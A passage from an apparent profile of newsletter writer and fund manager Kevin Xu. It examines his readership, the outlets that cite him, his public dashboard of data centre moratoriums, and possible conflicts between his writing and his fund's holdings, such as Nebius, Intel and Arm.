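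His forecast for closed models is in tension with his 2023 claim that everyone now agreed that models alone don't protect a company from competitors. He now expects Anthropic and OpenAI to stay on top because their models are better or "sticky", meaning that customers find them hard to leave. The two views are compatible if stickiness matters most, since habit and the difficulty of switching would be protecting the companies. But if quality matters most, their position depends on staying ahead of models like Kimi K3.

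Xu calls the split likely and desirable and promises to argue for it from time to time. He also says the model business is too confusing for him to invest in.

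## Who reads it, and what the author's fund means for them

Xu gave his most detailed readership figures in December 2024, when he said Interconnected had more than 10,000 subscribers, including "at least seven national governments" and a sizable group of institutional investors. He said "hundreds" of the subscribers were paying members. Neither his About page nor his Substack introduction has a newer count.

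Xu doesn't name the governments or explain how he identified them. If he used email addresses, a "government" could be a department that circulates his posts or one junior official who subscribed out of curiosity. He also doesn't say whether he counts people twice if they are on both the website's list and Substack's.

If "hundreds" means 200 to 999 people, 2% to 10% of subscribers were paying. At $100 each, they would bring in $20,000 to $100,000 a year, or slightly less if some early members still pay the old price. The fund is probably a bigger business than the newsletter.

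Not all subscribers read the newsletter, but Substack's like counts give a rough idea of how people respond. Xu published 12 posts there between late July and mid-November 2025. One about a new DeepSeek model got 109 likes, the other free posts got 23 to 43, and the members-only posts got 5 to 19. On Xu's *Sovereign AI* page, a December 2025 post about the United Arab Emirates has 58 likes, while none of the six posts from 2023 and 2024 has more than 18. The Substack audience has probably grown, though likes don't include people who read the website or the email without clicking.

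At the end of 2025, Xu wrote on Interconnected that following his own curiosity had "definitely led to slower subscriber growth". He apologised to readers who had come for one subject and got another, and called some of his favourite posts of the year "duds". His most-liked post was about the most talked-about Chinese lab, which partly supports his explanation. But publishing less often probably also left him with fewer subscribers.

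### Who cites him

On his About page, Xu lists 17 news outlets that have "cited or published" his work, which covers both reporters quoting him and editors running his articles. The list has 43 items if each outlet without numbered links counts as one, including seven in the New York Times and six each in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. This is good evidence that journalists find him useful, but it doesn't show how many of them read the newsletter.

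The Japanese part of the same page reproduces four Twitter endorsements from August to November 2020. Jonathan Cheng, the Wall Street Journal's China bureau chief, praised a piece on the bidding for TikTok. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley called an article Xu had written for Wired a "must read". David Barboza, a former New York Times correspondent, announced Xu's first column for The Wire China, which Barboza had founded, so he had his own reason to promote it. Matt Sheehan, then a fellow at the Paulson Institute, a think tank on US-China relations, called Interconnected "the best newsletter I've subscribed to this year". Only Sheehan clearly recommended the newsletter as a whole, and all four wrote before Xu turned to AI or started a fund.

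Xu also has contributor pages at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, and at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China. In October 2024, he joined a ChinaFile discussion of TikTok's legal fight.

Xu's influence is harder to establish, because that requires showing that a decision or text would have been different without him. Xu says he sometimes goes to Washington at his own expense for closed-door sessions on national competitiveness. These give him access to policymakers, but he doesn't credit the newsletter with changing any particular policy. The decisions he most clearly attributes to his published research are his own investments.

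### The data centre dashboard

That research is his dashboard of local moratoriums on data centres, which is also the best example of his work's reach. In Interconnected Capital's February 2026 annual letter, Xu warned that candidates from both parties might turn against AI data centres in the midterm elections. He had noticed that Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and Ron DeSantis, a conservative governor, were both speaking out against the data centres. He then built the dashboard for the fund and put a public version on its website, as he explained in Interconnected's *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag* (2026).

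The tracker covers moratoriums since January 2023. Xu relied mainly on local news, because national outlets miss many decisions by counties and townships, and he linked each entry to its source. A map shows the bans spreading over time, and users can overlay close races for governor and the House of Representatives. Other views show each pause's length and the reasons officials gave. The first public version had 37 active moratoriums, most of them one-year pauses, and zoning was the most common reason. By 17 April, according to a letter from Interconnected Capital (2026), 44 counties had active bans. Of these, 26 had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 17 for Kamala Harris. These figures leave one county unaccounted for, but they suggest that opposition isn't limited to the left.

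Xu had taken up a growing issue early. In October, ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported pauses or bans in nearly 500 towns, cities and counties, though its definition may be broader than his.

In his July letter for Interconnected Capital, Xu wrote that many media outlets and research firms had contacted him about linking to the dashboard or using it in stories. Morgan Stanley had put a screenshot of it in a slide deck for clients without telling him, though that doesn't show that any client traded because of it. The Hale Strategic Resources Initiative, a policy newsletter, cited the dashboard to argue that the next bottleneck in AI may be the communities asked to host its infrastructure. The dashboard has therefore reached people who may never have subscribed to Interconnected.

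Xu says that tracking the moratoriums led directly to investment decisions that strengthened his portfolio, though he doesn't say which decisions. Since the dashboard began as an internal tool, the fund had the information before readers did. That is normal for an investor, but it is a reason to look at what the fund owns.

### What the fund buys

Interconnected Capital is a "long-only" fund, which normally means that it buys shares it expects to rise and doesn't bet on others falling. Its "picks and shovels" include hardware and software companies. Xu first looks for a promising technology, then asks whether geopolitics will help or hurt it, then picks a company and waits for a low enough price. He wants to earn an average of 30% a year for 30 years, which would multiply the original investment about 2,600 times.

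Xu's current fund dates from 1 October 2024, after a round he called "friends and family of Interconnected" in *Q3 2024* (2024). In that letter and several later ones, he invited accredited investors (people whom regulators consider rich or expert enough for private funds) to ask for his results, so the newsletter has also advertised the fund. He took on 18 outside investors in 2025, then closed the fund to new ones unless a current investor strongly recommended them. He doesn't disclose the fund's size. In 2026 he planned to spend more time getting to know large institutions, so some of the institutional investors who read him may also be potential clients.

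The letters list these positions:

| Company | Business | 31 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Cloud computing for AI | Shares | Shares |
| Intel | Chips | Shares | Shares |
| Ciena | Networking equipment | Shares | Shares |
| UiPath | Office automation software | Shares | None |
| WeRide | Self-driving vehicles | Shares | None |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines | None | Shares and puts |
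| Ouster | Laser sensors | None | Shares |
| Arm | Chip designs | None | Puts only |

A put is an option to sell a share at a set price, so it gains value when the share price falls. Xu started using puts in 2026 to protect the fund after a bad fourth quarter.

Because the fund has so few holdings, its results swing widely. By Xu's account it roughly doubled in the third quarter of 2025, fell steeply in the fourth, and roughly doubled again in the second quarter of 2026. These quarterly figures are unaudited and before fees. He also reports that only one of the three areas he picked for 2025 worked out, and that an investment in software shares in early 2026 cost the fund 2.45%.

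### Writing about his own shares

An investor who owns a company's shares gains when other people buy them, so he has a reason to praise the company. Xu's strategy makes this conflict of interest more of a problem. In his July 2025 letter for Interconnected Capital (2025), he sorted his holdings into "poorly understood" companies, such as Nebius, and "misunderstood" ones, such as Intel and Alibaba. He wrote that the first group required "a lot of educating and waiting" and the second "a lot of convincing and correcting". A newsletter is a good tool for educating and convincing people. In the same letter, he cited Interconnected's articles on Alibaba's cloud business as a rare source on a division he thought the market undervalued.

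There is no sign that the newsletter has moved a share price. Nebius shares rose 49% in a day in September 2025, but that followed a contract with Microsoft worth up to $19.4 billion. Xu recounts this in *Nebius* (2025), a diary of the investment for paying members. The more likely harm is that readers mistake a shareholder's view for a neutral one.

Nebius is the main test, because Xu has written so much about it. The company is what was left of Yandex, the Russian internet group, after it sold its Russian businesses. The fund already owned shares on 1 January 2025, according to the list in Xu's *2024 Annual Letter* (2025). In February, in Interconnected's *Nebius Part 1*, he called it one of the most compelling ideas in its field and mentioned that it was in his portfolio. In *Nebius Part 2*, he discussed what it might be worth and was pleased that few on Wall Street had heard of it, since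 he could evaluate the business without noise and "wait for others to catch up". He didn't mention the holding there, but he did set out serious challenges, including competition from the giant cloud companies.

Xu publishes his holdings, so a determined reader can usually find out what he owns. But the lists omit the size of each position, the price he paid and the dates he traded, and the free letters of 2026 came out 17 to 40 days after the dates they cover. In 2025 he kept two letters, Xu's *Q1 2025* and Xu's *Q3 2025 Update*, for paying members, so free readers got no new list between early February and 20 July, or from then until February 2026. A paid profile of Intel's chief executive, Xu's *Lip-Bu Tan* (2025), appeared on 12 July under a headline calling him "the Tiger Dad Intel Needs". The first free letter to list Intel as a holding came out eight days later.

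A list can quickly go out of date, as happened with Arm. In April 2026 Xu wrote that he had "always been fond of Arm" and had bought its shares. By the end of June he held puts on Arm and no shares. He describes his puts as hedges, and they may protect the fund against a general fall in chip shares, but they still gain value if Arm falls. A reader who had bought Arm because of the April letter would have learned of the change on 22 July, without an explanation.

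Xu also says he has a "general rule" against publishing the kind of stock analysis he does for the fund, because it would undermine the newsletter's purpose of learning and tempt him to promote stocks. He gave this as the reason the post *CoreWeave vs Nebius* had taken him out of his comfort zone. He wrote it with Howe Wang, who runs a newsletter on government contracts and data centre construction, just before CoreWeave's shares began trading in March 2025.

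The two companies rent out AI chips, and the post compares them in detail. CoreWeave supplied bare machines to a few very large customers, and Microsoft alone accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024. CoreWeave owed about $8 billion and had $1.4 billion in cash. Nebius added more software, served many smaller customers, and had about $2.5 billion in cash and almost no debt. Xu and Wang concluded that Nebius probably had more time to become sustainably profitable, and that investors should consider that it was paying for its own expansion. They also reported a customer's complaint about slow support at Nebius and described CoreWeave's strengths fairly. But the post doesn't say that Xu's fund was invested in Nebius, and readers had to follow a link to the February articles to find out.

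The post was also less of an exception than Xu suggests. The second February article discusses price, cash and risks much as an investment analyst would, and the members' diary explains how he built his position. His rule may keep most investment analysis out of the newsletter, but it hasn't kept out analysis of the company in which his interest is clearest.

His disclosure was much better in Interconnected's October 2025 post *Europe's Hidden Sovereign AI Gem*, where he told readers near the start that Nebius was an important position in his fund. He then urged the European Union's leaders to rely on Nebius for sovereign AI, and described several European rivals as weak, indebted or unproven. He added that government deals weren't central to his reasons for investing. Even so, officials in Brussels should treat the post as a shareholder's case, and his disclosure lets them do so.

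When Xu announced the fund on Interconnected in 2023, he said that investing gave him "skin in the game" in the things he was trying to understand. He compared investing to investigative journalism, as Warren Buffett has. Having money at stake gives him a reason to research a company properly before he buys. It also aligns his interests with those of the fund's investors, and he says the bad fourth quarter of 2025 halved his performance fee. But he can sell shares before his readers know, and while he owns them he benefits if readers think well of the company. For this reason, many newsrooms forbid reporters to own shares in companies they cover.

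Xu's strongest protection against a conflict of interest is that he doesn't invest in companies for their AI models, which are now the subject of much of his writing. He therefore has no direct stake in whether readers prefer Kimi to Claude. His writing and investments overlapped more a year earlier, when the fund owned Alibaba shares and Xu gave the company's Qwen models as one of his reasons for optimism.

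It doesn't remove indirect interests either. Xu was invested in Nebius when he co-wrote the June 2026 op-ed against a broad American ban on open-weight models. Nebius has sold access to such models, including DeepSeek's, so a ban could hurt the company. Xu had been defending open source since 2020, before he had a fund, so the investment doesn't explain his opinion.
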